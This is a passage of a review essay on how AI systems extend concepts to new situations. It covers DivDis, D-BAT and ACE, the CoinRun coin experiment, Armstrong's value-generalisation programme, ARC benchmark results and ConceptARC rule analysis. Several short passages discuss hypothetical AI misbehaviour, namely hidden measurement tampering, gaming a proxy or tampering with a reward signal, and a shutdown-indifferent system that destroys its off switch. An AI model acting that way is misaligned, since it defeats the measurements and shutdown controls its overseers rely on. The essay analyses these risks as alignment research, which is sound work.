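Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds with every exception removed from the labelled set. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. Choosing the better member of the ordinary pair gave 36.0%, so the gain depended on training the heads to disagree. With four labels from the new data, DivDis outperformed two methods that used 128 labels for further training. On pictures that paired a handwritten digit with a car or truck, one label was enough to identify the better head.

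The results were weaker on CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which gender correlated with hair colour. In the standard version, where the training data included some exceptions to this correlation, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% whether researchers chose its settings using group labels or average accuracy. An alternative called JTT scored 81.1% with group labels but only 40.6% with average accuracy. This makes DivDis easier to use without group labels, but not necessarily more accurate.

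### How much disagreement to demand

DivDis trains classifiers to make statistically independent predictions, so it works best when the concept and correlate disagree on about half of the new pictures. A related method, D-BAT, trains one classifier after another and rewards each for disagreeing with earlier ones on every new picture, so it works best when the concept and correlate always disagree on those pictures.

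Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, proposed a method that doesn't need either proportion. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Its user specifies a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of new inputs on which the concepts disagree. With two heads and two classes, labelled 0 and 1, the method works roughly as follows:

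1. Train both heads to fit the labelled data.
2. For each unlabelled input, estimate the probability that head 1 should answer 0 and head 2 should answer 1, and the probability of the reverse.
3. Select the inputs with the highest probability for each combination. With 1,000 inputs and a lower bound of 10%, this could mean 50 for each.
4. Train the heads to give those conflicting answers more confidently, while continuing to fit the labelled data.
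5. Repeat the selection as the heads change, raising the number of selected inputs gradually to the chosen bound.

For the first combination, the added loss is:

average over selected inputs x of [loss(0; x, head 1) + loss(1; x, head 2)]

The other 900 inputs don't contribute to this loss, so the heads can all still classify an ordinary cow on grass as a cow.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and language datasets in which the correlate matched the label perfectly during training. They varied the mix rate of the new data from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the actual rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% or more and poorly below that. ACE therefore works on a wider range of data than DivDis or D-BAT, but it still needs a good estimate of the mix rate.

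They also tested the standard version of Waterbirds, which includes exceptions in the labelled set. The table gives accuracy in percent. The background column shows how well each method's other head identified the background, although it had learned only from bird labels.

| Method | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 51.1 | 63.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 33.1 | 68.7 |
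| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8 | 70.9 | 90.7 |

ACE improved on DivDis most clearly in separating the background from the bird. Its three-point lead in worst-group accuracy was smaller than the variation between DivDis runs. The researchers used labelled test data to decide which head to count as the bird classifier, so the scores don't reflect mistakes in choosing between heads.

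Choosing the bound without labels is harder. Daniels and colleagues tried a range of bounds and looked for the highest one that didn't noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This gave a very strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderate one on more realistic datasets, but they set the threshold using information about the correct answers.

The team also applied ACE to measurement tampering, where a model must distinguish real successes from failures that someone has hidden by altering the measurements. ACE nearly matched the best method on one of two datasets and beat the simpler baselines on the other. Unlike ACE, the best method used information about the separate measurements.

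### Disagreement about the wrong thing

Two classifiers can disagree even when neither has learned the intended concept. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves this for classifiers flexible enough to give any combination of labels to new data.

Suppose there are two new pictures and the correct label for both is 1. Three classifiers all fit the training data, but label the new pictures (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Any two of them disagree on at least half of the new pictures, yet none gets more than half right. In general, for n new pictures, there can be 2n − 1 such classifiers, none more than 50% accurate. In practice, disagreement helps only if the network already tends to learn meaningful features.

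Benoit and colleagues tested how much those preferences matter by running DivDis and D-BAT with different architectures and kinds of pretraining. Replacing the best choice with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no model was best on both datasets they used. Networks that performed well on ImageNet didn't reliably perform well with these methods.

Adding more classifiers didn't help either. On the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with both two and five classifiers, and DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. These figures come from the second-best network for each method, which partly explains why they are much lower than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported.

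The unlabelled data matter as much as the network. Moving away from a method's best mix rate lowered accuracy by up to 30 points. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues tested two sets of unlabelled pictures with the same training pictures. With one set, a simple fully connected network trained with D-BAT scored 89.2% and a ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. With the other, the simple network scored 55.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 77.0%.

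Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE has the same basic limitation, since its heads may learn to disagree about unrelated features. All of these methods also need new data in which the relevant features conflict. If every bird in the unlabelled set were on its usual background, the data would give neither classifier a basis for separating bird from background.

### Returning for the coin

In their CoinRun experiment, Armstrong and colleagues used ACE to identify possible goals. They first trained an agent with the coin at the end of each level. They then had it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. From these recordings and the original training data, ACE produced two possible reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

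The team tried both ways of choosing. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two rewards. For a second agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each reward and picked the image that showed the intended goal. The second agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the changed levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
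|---|---|
| Simple program that goes right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

In the level where the ordinary agent jumped against the wall, the final ACE agent went back for the coin. This is good evidence that one human answer can correct a goal if the system offers the right choice. But the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong. The agent may have missed some coins because of limited skill rather than a wrong goal.

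Unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agents also had data from the changed levels. The team didn't compare them with an agent trained with randomly placed coins in 2% of levels, a simpler remedy for anyone who already knew about the problem. ACE is more useful when designers have unlabelled examples of a new setting but don't know what has changed.

### Armstrong's programme on value generalisation

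In August 2026, Armstrong, in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, proposed extending this work from coins and birds to human values. He defines value generalisation as the ability to apply people's values correctly in situations that neither they nor the AI system have encountered. The proposed research has three parts:

1. **Notice that a situation is new in a way that matters.** An assistant that pays bills might receive a redesigned invoice, which is probably harmless, or a request to use a different bank account, which may not be.
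2. **Select the relevant concepts.** The assistant has to work out that the issue is possible fraud, so that it can ask its owner a useful question.
3. **Extend those concepts to reach a decision.** It should then look for problems with the decision and revise it if necessary.

Armstrong thinks each part would be useful on its own. A system that achieved only the first could stop when it met a situation it couldn't handle. He believes people do much of this without conscious reasoning, so he doubts that training a model on written accounts of moral reasoning would be enough.

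### A plucked chicken

Armstrong's more contentious claim is that large language models, which learn mainly from text, can discuss competing values well but often fail to question whether a description contains the right concepts. He illustrates this with the story that Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken.

Armstrong's test retold the story without mentioning a chicken. A scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this individual isn't really human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. Another says the fellow fits the definition. Armstrong asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 who was right.

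Claude sided with the second listener. It recognised the similarity to the story about Diogenes and suggested that the first listener should have used a plucked bird, but it didn't consider that the small, pale fellow might already be one. Armstrong takes this as evidence that the model accepted the description too readily.

The test is suggestive but weak, because it consists of one answer from one model. Armstrong also admits that the wording is misleading, since "fellow" often means a person. He doesn't report giving the same text to people, many of whom might also assume that the fellow was human. One reader objected that people watching Diogenes would see the chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on. Under Firestone's conditions, a fair comparison would give people the same text or give the model a picture.

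Armstrong also claims more broadly that language models lack "strong generalisation", his term for the mix of abilities that lets people work and plan in new situations. He says that AI still feels on the verge of general intelligence, as it did in 2022, and that success on benchmarks hasn't carried over to the real world. This is too sweeping, because by late 2026 models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, including work on real products. Large vision models had also performed well on LAION-C's unfamiliar distortions.

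A narrower version of his claim has better support. Even strong models can lose accuracy when a task changes, as Gemini 4 did when visual puzzles were harder or looked different. That suggests these models do generalise, but imperfectly.

Armstrong's other example is driving. He says that fully autonomous cars don't exist because their AI can't handle new situations consistently. Waymo does carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, but its cars can ask remote staff for guidance when a situation is unclear. Its service shows that autonomy can be useful without full generalisation, and that the first part of Armstrong's programme, knowing when to ask, has practical value.

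### The argument for making it explicit

Armstrong's case for the programme doesn't depend entirely on the weaknesses of current models. Its main premises are:

1. People express goals using concepts such as "human" and "suffering", which nobody can define precisely for every possible future.
2. A powerful system that maximises a goal will tend to find unusual situations in which the stated goal and the intended one come apart, because those may offer the highest score.
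3. Many familiar failures of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, are therefore failures to extend a concept. They include gaming a proxy measure and tampering with a reward signal.
4. Designers can't avoid the problem by securing one safety property at a time, because each property also needs extending to new situations.
5. Knowing what people would want is not the same as acting on it, so the extended values have to become part of the system's goals.
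6. Better knowledge of the world won't supply this automatically. Scientists can discard a concept that stops being useful, as they did with the life force of vitalism, but a system told to prevent suffering can't just discard "suffering".

He concludes that alignment requires an explicit method for value generalisation, which researchers should develop while AI systems are still relatively weak.

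CoinRun supports the first three premises on a small scale. The argument also depends heavily on the fourth, since needing some generalisation doesn't mean needing a complete solution. Armstrong defends the fourth premise with the example of a system designed to be indifferent to being switched off, which wouldn't resist but might melt down the off switch to make a commemorative coin. This shows that indifference isn't enough, but it doesn't prove that combining several partial safeguards with human supervision must fail. Armstrong accepts that people could supply some of the missing judgement, though he doubts that this would be reliable in very unfamiliar situations.

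### Scaling, scope and risk

One objection is that larger models and broader training may supply the skill without a separate programme. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It trained two vision-language models on questions containing misleading correlations. As the variety of correlations increased, the models got better at handling types they hadn't trained on. They also got worse at ordinary questions, so they may partly have learned to avoid the obvious answer.

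Armstrong replies that designers keep fixing particular failures and new ones keep appearing. He concedes that his opponents can read the same history as steady progress. He also says that if models learn to generalise well, his research becomes more urgent, because a model that understands human values wouldn't necessarily follow them.

*Sharp left turn discourse: an opinionated review* considers a hypothetical stage at which an AI system repeatedly changes its own concepts, ideas and available options. Optimists expect a system that reliably obeys people now to keep doing so, while pessimists expect such large changes to break its obedience. The review argues that observing current language models can't settle the dispute, because they haven't reached that stage.

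Another objection is that value generalisation may not be a single problem. Spotting an unusual invoice, separating birds from backgrounds and deciding what counts as suffering might require different methods. Armstrong calls grouping these problems together a judgement call, and says the programme depends on it more than on anything else. He proposes to test the grouping by trying it. Quick progress on several problems would support it, while a collection of unrelated fixes would count against it.

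Existing experiments don't yet show that one method will be enough. DivDis and ACE mostly separate two features that researchers chose in advance, and a person can tell them apart by looking at a few pictures. Pictures may not be able to show the difference when the concept is more abstract. One reader of Armstrong's earlier work pointed out that an advanced system would need to explain the ambiguity in terms a person could understand. If the system relies on its own judgement to decide how to ask the question, the person's answer may no longer be an independent check on that judgement.

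The third objection is that the research could make AI more dangerous. Armstrong agrees that it would probably increase capabilities. To extend "smiling" to "happy", for example, a system would need to learn how smiles relate to feelings, hormones and the brain, and how each can change independently. Similar methods would help it pursue almost any other goal. He still favours starting early because he thinks a capability gain is safer in a weak system and alignment will eventually require the research.

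This is in tension with Armstrong's account of current models. If they lack a crucial human ability, supplying it could remove one of the main limits on what they can do. The research would add less risk if models are already acquiring the ability, but that would also weaken the case that it is missing. As a safeguard, Armstrong proposes a company whose independent ethics board owns the technology and can block its use. He acknowledges that the board would have little power if employees could easily continue the work elsewhere.

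## Grid puzzles and unintended rules

CoinRun's agent couldn't explain its goal, so researchers had to infer it from where the agent went. Language models can write down the rule behind an answer, which gives researchers another way to check whether a model has found the intended concept. One study checked models' rules this way on grid puzzles from ARC, a family of tests on which the best AI systems' scores have risen from near zero to over 90%.

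### How an ARC puzzle works

François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. It later became ARC-AGI-1, the first of three tests. Each puzzle typically has three pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

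A simple example comes from ConceptARC, a related collection. The grids contain coloured shapes at different heights, and the rule is to remove the top shape and the bottom one. Here is a simplified version in which all the shapes are the same size:

| Grid | Shapes before, from top to bottom | Shapes after |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | blue, green, yellow, red | green, yellow |
| Demonstration 2 | red, orange, cyan, green | orange, cyan |
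| New grid | cyan, red, blue, grey | ? |

The right answer keeps the red and blue shapes.

Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how well it performs skills it has practised. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains how the puzzles are meant to prevent practice. People wrote every puzzle by hand, each puzzle has its own logic, and the puzzles used for official scores are not public. Solvers need no language or factual knowledge, only what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes the ideas of an object, a small number and an enclosed space, which children typically have before the age of four. Each puzzle should therefore apply a new rule to concepts that everyone already has.

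Human scores vary with the puzzles and the people tested. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while Beger and colleagues cite an average of 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Larger language models scored little better at first. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and a yearly competition. During the 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles.

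ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with the same format and more complex rules. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, but the winning competition entry that year scored only 24%. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Chen's system ran offline, so it couldn't use a commercial model over the internet (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

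The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Chollet and colleagues verified a system by the start-up Poetiq that has a model check and improve its own answers. The system raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at nearly 40 times the cost per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported that Poetiq then reached 75% on the public puzzles using GPT-5.2 with very high reasoning. Beger and colleagues got only about 23% from GPT-5.2 on the public puzzles with a plain prompt and medium reasoning.

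### Solving a puzzle by searching or training

Many of the successful systems search for a program that carries out the hidden rule. A typical search has four steps:

1. Write many candidate programs that might turn the first grid of each pair into the second.
2. Run them on the demonstrations and compare the results with the correct grids.
3. Revise the most promising programs and test them again.
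4. Run the best program on the new grid.

Test-time training instead takes a neural network already trained on other data and trains it further on the new puzzle's demonstrations before it answers. Chollet and colleagues credit this method with the top competition scores of 2024 and 2025.

Some systems solve puzzles with very little prior learning. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random values for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, yet it solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Case and Danger used program search without a neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Neither system can have memorised the answers from similar puzzles, although their designers built in some useful assumptions.

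By late 2026, competitors were combining many techniques. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an openly available language model separately write and test programs, and another stage inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this result to many complementary choices rather than any single one.

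All these methods check a rule against the demonstrations, so they need an inductive bias to choose between rules that fit equally well. Case and Danger's program and CompressARC are both biased toward shorter descriptions.

### Familiarity with the format

Keeping the scoring puzzles private stops a model from memorising their answers, but it doesn't make the puzzles unfamiliar. Chollet and colleagues think that models now benefit from training on large numbers of similar public puzzles. They cite a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC software usually gives a model each grid as rows of digits, with 3 standing for green and 6 for magenta. The test instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but Gemini's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", so it had evidently seen this colour code before. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether AI companies trained on such data deliberately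 or how much it helped.

Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "#", which leaves every puzzle's logic unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy, averaged over two runs, fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers infer that the model relied too heavily on the usual digits. This was a preliminary test of one model, and strings of punctuation might be harder to process for other reasons. But a system that had learned only the intended rules shouldn't lose a third of its ARC-AGI-2 score when the symbols change.

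### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model receives a 64-by-64 grid of numbers representing colours and a list of permitted actions. It isn't told what the objects are, how they behave or how to win, so it has to find out by acting.

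The score is based on how many actions a player needs for each level, relative to the median among people who completed it. For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played the games, with one attempt at each. At least two people completed every game, so ARC Prize calls the test fully solvable by humans. But in the 25 public games, people reached the end in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). A score of 100% therefore represents the typical efficiency of people who succeeded, not what an average person would achieve across all the games.

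When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, the news site The Decoder reported. The best verified score Zeng and colleagues listed in July was 7.78%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

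With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the record grows too long, compaction shortens it so that the model can keep using earlier work. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting, and at least 96.7% at every setting with the adapter.

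OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a public game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and use compaction. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that such settings are fair if they weren't made for ARC-AGI-3, are available to all users, and are reported along with the cost.

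The two harnesses test somewhat different abilities. The standard one makes it easier to compare companies' models and also tests whether a model knows what to write down. The adapter is arguably closer to the human test, because people remember their earlier thinking between moves. The scores Faisal reported in December show similar gaps for newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
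|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

More specialised software can have an even larger effect. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without the harness and 95.35% with it. Part of the gain may come from reruns, because when the model scored below 80 on a game, the team ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better score.

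With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Counting actions measures how much experience of a game a player needs, but not how much the player thinks. A model can reason at great length before each move, while the human participants attempted about nine games in 90 minutes.

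### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

All these scores measure whether a system gets the right answer. To examine how models reach their answers, Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, which has 480 tasks covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "same and different" and "above and below". Its designers made the tasks easy for people and used each concept in several ways.

The team tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to give the finished grid and state the rule in words. The team compared the results with answers from an earlier study, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures, drew the finished grid in an editor and explained their rule.

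People got 73% of the grids right. When the models received the grids as digits, o3 scored 77.1%, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, all with medium reasoning. Some of Claude's errors were only in layout, such as adding brackets around rows. Accepting those answers would have raised its score to 72.5%.

The team then sorted the stated rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations in some other way, and a wrong rule doesn't fit them. When working from text, o3 and Gemini each gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of their correct grids, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. In these tests, the models could run Python code.

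### Sorting shapes by colour number

The puzzle about removing the top and bottom shapes shows how an unintended rule can work. Claude gave the intended rule. Gemini instead proposed sorting the shapes from smallest to largest, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two.

This rule fitted every demonstration in the real puzzle, but gave the wrong grid in the test. The simplified version shows how that can happen. Since its shapes are all the same size, only the colour numbers matter:

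| Grid | Shapes from top to bottom | Left by the intended rule | Left by Gemini's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | blue (1), green (3), yellow (4), red (2) | green, yellow | green, yellow |
| Demonstration 2 | red (2), orange (7), cyan (8), green (3) | orange, cyan | orange, cyan |
| New grid | cyan (8), red (2), blue (1), grey (5) | red, blue | cyan, grey |

In both demonstrations, the top and bottom shapes happen to have the two lowest numbers, so the numbers correlate with position, just as snow correlated with wolves. In the new grid, the middle shapes have the lowest numbers, so the position rule and the number rule give opposite answers.

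An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, each grid is a single row and the solver must output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colour numbers and pick the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. The rule produced the correct grid by coincidence, so it would have passed a test that scored only grids.

Other unintended rules did not involve colour numbers. In one puzzle, the task was to find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping pile. Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest proportion of the rectangle around it. That often works, because the shapes on top hide part of the one below, but it could pick out a thin or hollow shape on top instead. In text puzzles about such piles, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended.

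### Right rules and wrong grids

Accuracy fell sharply when the models received the puzzles as images. Without Python, all three scored between 4% and 6%. With Python, two stayed below 7%, but o3 reached 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grids.

The models' rules were better than their answers. The table shows the percentage of all 480 tasks for which each model, with Python available, produced the right grid, and the percentage for which it produced the intended rule. The rule figures for text add together the shares that Beger and colleagues report for right and wrong grids.

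| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

o3's accuracy was more than twice as high with text as with images, but the gap was much smaller when it was scored on intended rules. Accuracy therefore overstated how well o3 and Gemini did with text and understated how well they did with images. Claude's accuracy with text was about equal to its intended-rule score.

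Many of the failures with images came from misreading or misdrawing the grid. The models often got its size wrong, put an object slightly out of place or confused colours. The team found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. A model that writes "remove the top and bottom shapes" but then produces a grid one row too short fails the test, even though it recognised the concept in the demonstrations.

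The size of the answer grid also mattered. With text and Python, o3 scored 80% on counting puzzles, which often require only a small grid, compared with 61% for people. On puzzles about removing visual clutter, where the solver must reproduce most of a large grid, o3 scored 47%, compared with 89% for people. The models also often used unintended rules on the clutter puzzles, so grid size was not the only difficulty.

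### How much the comparison with people shows

People saw colours, while the models in the text condition received digits. A person couldn't have sorted the shapes by colour number, because the picture contained no numbers. People might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from rows of digits, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Firestone warns about this kind of mismatch in inputs when he asks researchers to give people and machines the same limits.

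Even when o3 saw pictures, 30% of its correct grids came with unintended or wrong rules, so the digits can't explain all of its shortcuts. But a model may state a rule that looks like a shortcut because it misread the picture.

The data on human rules are also incomplete. The original study collected no rules for incorrect grids, and the team couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave with correct grids. The 7% figure counts none of these unclear rules as unintended or wrong. Excluding them raises it to about 9%, and counting them all as unintended or wrong raises it to 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That extreme is unlikely, since people who explain themselves badly may still have the right idea, but the true difference between people and o3 could be smaller than 20 percentage points.

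One member of the team classified each rule by hand and another reviewed it. To check consistency, four members independently graded 192 rules. Pairs of graders agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, which is good but leaves room for dispute. One Gemini rule graded as unintended treated a cell as outside a shape if it touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. That is close to an ordinary definition of "outside", so the rule may have been the intended concept expressed in terms of cells.

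A stated rule may also fail to describe how a model found its answer. For every model, the rules matched the grids that came with them in over 90% of cases. This makes the rules useful evidence, but a model could still find a grid one way and then write a rule that fits it.

The models' rules also varied between attempts. When the team ran 48 tasks three times, overall accuracy hardly changed, but each model's rules received the same grade all three times on only about 55% of tasks. A single answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has or lacks a concept. Across all the text settings the team tried, o3 gave the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 tasks. At least one person gave it for 99% of tasks, though that figure pools answers from many people.

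### Whether an unintended rule is a fault

Beger and colleagues don't call unintended rules incorrect. The examples may fit more than one rule, as with the yellow gem and the red line. Unexpected patterns can also be valuable, for example when a model finds regularities in protein sequences that people have missed.

Chollet answers that ARC solvers are implicitly expected to prefer simple rules built from core knowledge. "Remove the top and bottom shapes" is simpler than a rule with a sorted list and a tie-breaker. But simplicity depends on how the solver receives the puzzle. A person looking at coloured shapes easily recognises which is on top and doesn't see the colour numbers. A program that receives rows of digits can sort numbers with one short instruction but needs several to find a shape.

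A better test is whether a rule still works after a change that shouldn't matter. Renumbering the colours doesn't change what a person sees, so a rule that then gives a different answer depends on which number happened to be assigned to each colour. Gemini's sorting rule fails this test, but its rule about "outside" passes. The rule for finding the bottom of a pile is also faulty, but only a new arrangement of shapes would reveal the fault.

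How much an unintended rule matters depends on what people want from the model. Any rule that gives the right grids is enough if they only need those particular puzzles solved, but if they want to give a model three examples and trust it with the next thousand cases, it has to continue as a person would. The claim that ARC measures humanlike abstraction also depends on models continuing as people would.

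### Whether Astra's results answer the study

The models in Beger and colleagues' main experiment are now well out of date. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence of general ability than high accuracy on ConceptARC, because a rule that works by coincidence is less likely to keep working for a whole game. The public ARC-AGI-3 games have six to ten levels each. A player who has misunderstood how something moves will usually find out when an action has an unexpected result, and will waste actions as a result of the mistake. Astra finished almost everything with fewer actions than most successful people needed.

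Astra's notes also suggest that it figured out how the games work. ARC Prize describes compact records of objects, positions and planned steps. In one game, Astra planned to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2 and then shorten the first to length 1. It used the mechanisms' colour numbers, 8 and 10, only as labels. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it wrote programs to find routes, fight, predict how guards would move and compare its predictions with what happened.

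These results are evidence against the suspicion that high ARC scores must come from shallow tricks. They don't show how often Astra finds the intended concept, because ARC Prize scored its actions and didn't systematically grade its notes. Astra also received the games as numbers representing colours, so its success is weak evidence about the difficulty models have with images. Gemini 4 solved most of Han and colleagues' visual puzzles, which suggests that this difficulty has eased.

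The games may also have become more familiar between March and September. ARC Prize published 25 of them, and people submitted nearly a million scorecards on them. Chollet and colleagues had already warned that models can adapt to a test when its public and private parts are too similar. ARC Prize says Astra's score is not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

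Repeating the ConceptARC study with current models would give a more direct answer. Researchers could renumber the colours at random, give people and models the same versions of the puzzles, and collect rules for wrong answers as well as right ones. If a model's accuracy stayed the same and its rules matched the intended ones as often as people's did, the main finding from 2025 would no longer apply to it.

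## Tests with definitions and with planetary orbits

A model that can state the right rule may still be unable to use it. Researchers have tested for this by asking language models to apply concepts the models can define. In another test, researchers trained a network to predict the paths of planets, then checked whether it could work out the force that moves them.

### Why an exam works for people

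A student who passes a good exam on game theory probably understands the subject, although the exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people and how it could fail for a model.

Their explanation is that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each leads to predictable mistakes. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher can therefore choose questions that test for the usual misunderstandings.

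The team puts this formally. An interpretation f of a concept gives each possible example or definition x a value of 1 if it accepts x as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S with this property:

for every interpretation f that people might have: if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose everyone who misunderstands haikus either expects 5, 8 and 5 syllables or accepts any poem of three lines. Asking whether a particular 5-8-5 poem is a haiku would identify both groups, because only people with the correct interpretation would say no. That one question would be a keystone. But a model that accepted only poems with an even number of letters might also say no, even though it would reject many real haikus.

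The guarantee applies to models if they can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages, for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation of the concept. The model's exam score would still predict its score on similar exam questions, but it might not predict how well the model uses the concept in other ways.

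### Defining a concept and using it

To measure how often this happens, the team chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept and then used it in three ways:

- **Classifying** meant deciding whether something was an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
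- **Generating** meant writing an example under extra conditions. A model might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
- **Editing** meant changing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on concepts that a model has defined correctly. Guessing would be right half the time when classifying, so the team doubled that rate:

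potemkin rate for classifying = 2 × share of wrong answers

A rate of 1 therefore means the model did no better than guessing. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing, so models misclassified about 28% of examples and failed 40% of the time on each of the other two tasks. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. It then halves all three rates, although the team had doubled only the first.

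Results for individual subjects varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when generating examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to generate an example from game theory. Each of these results comes from 11 or fewer answers, so the overall rates are more reliable.

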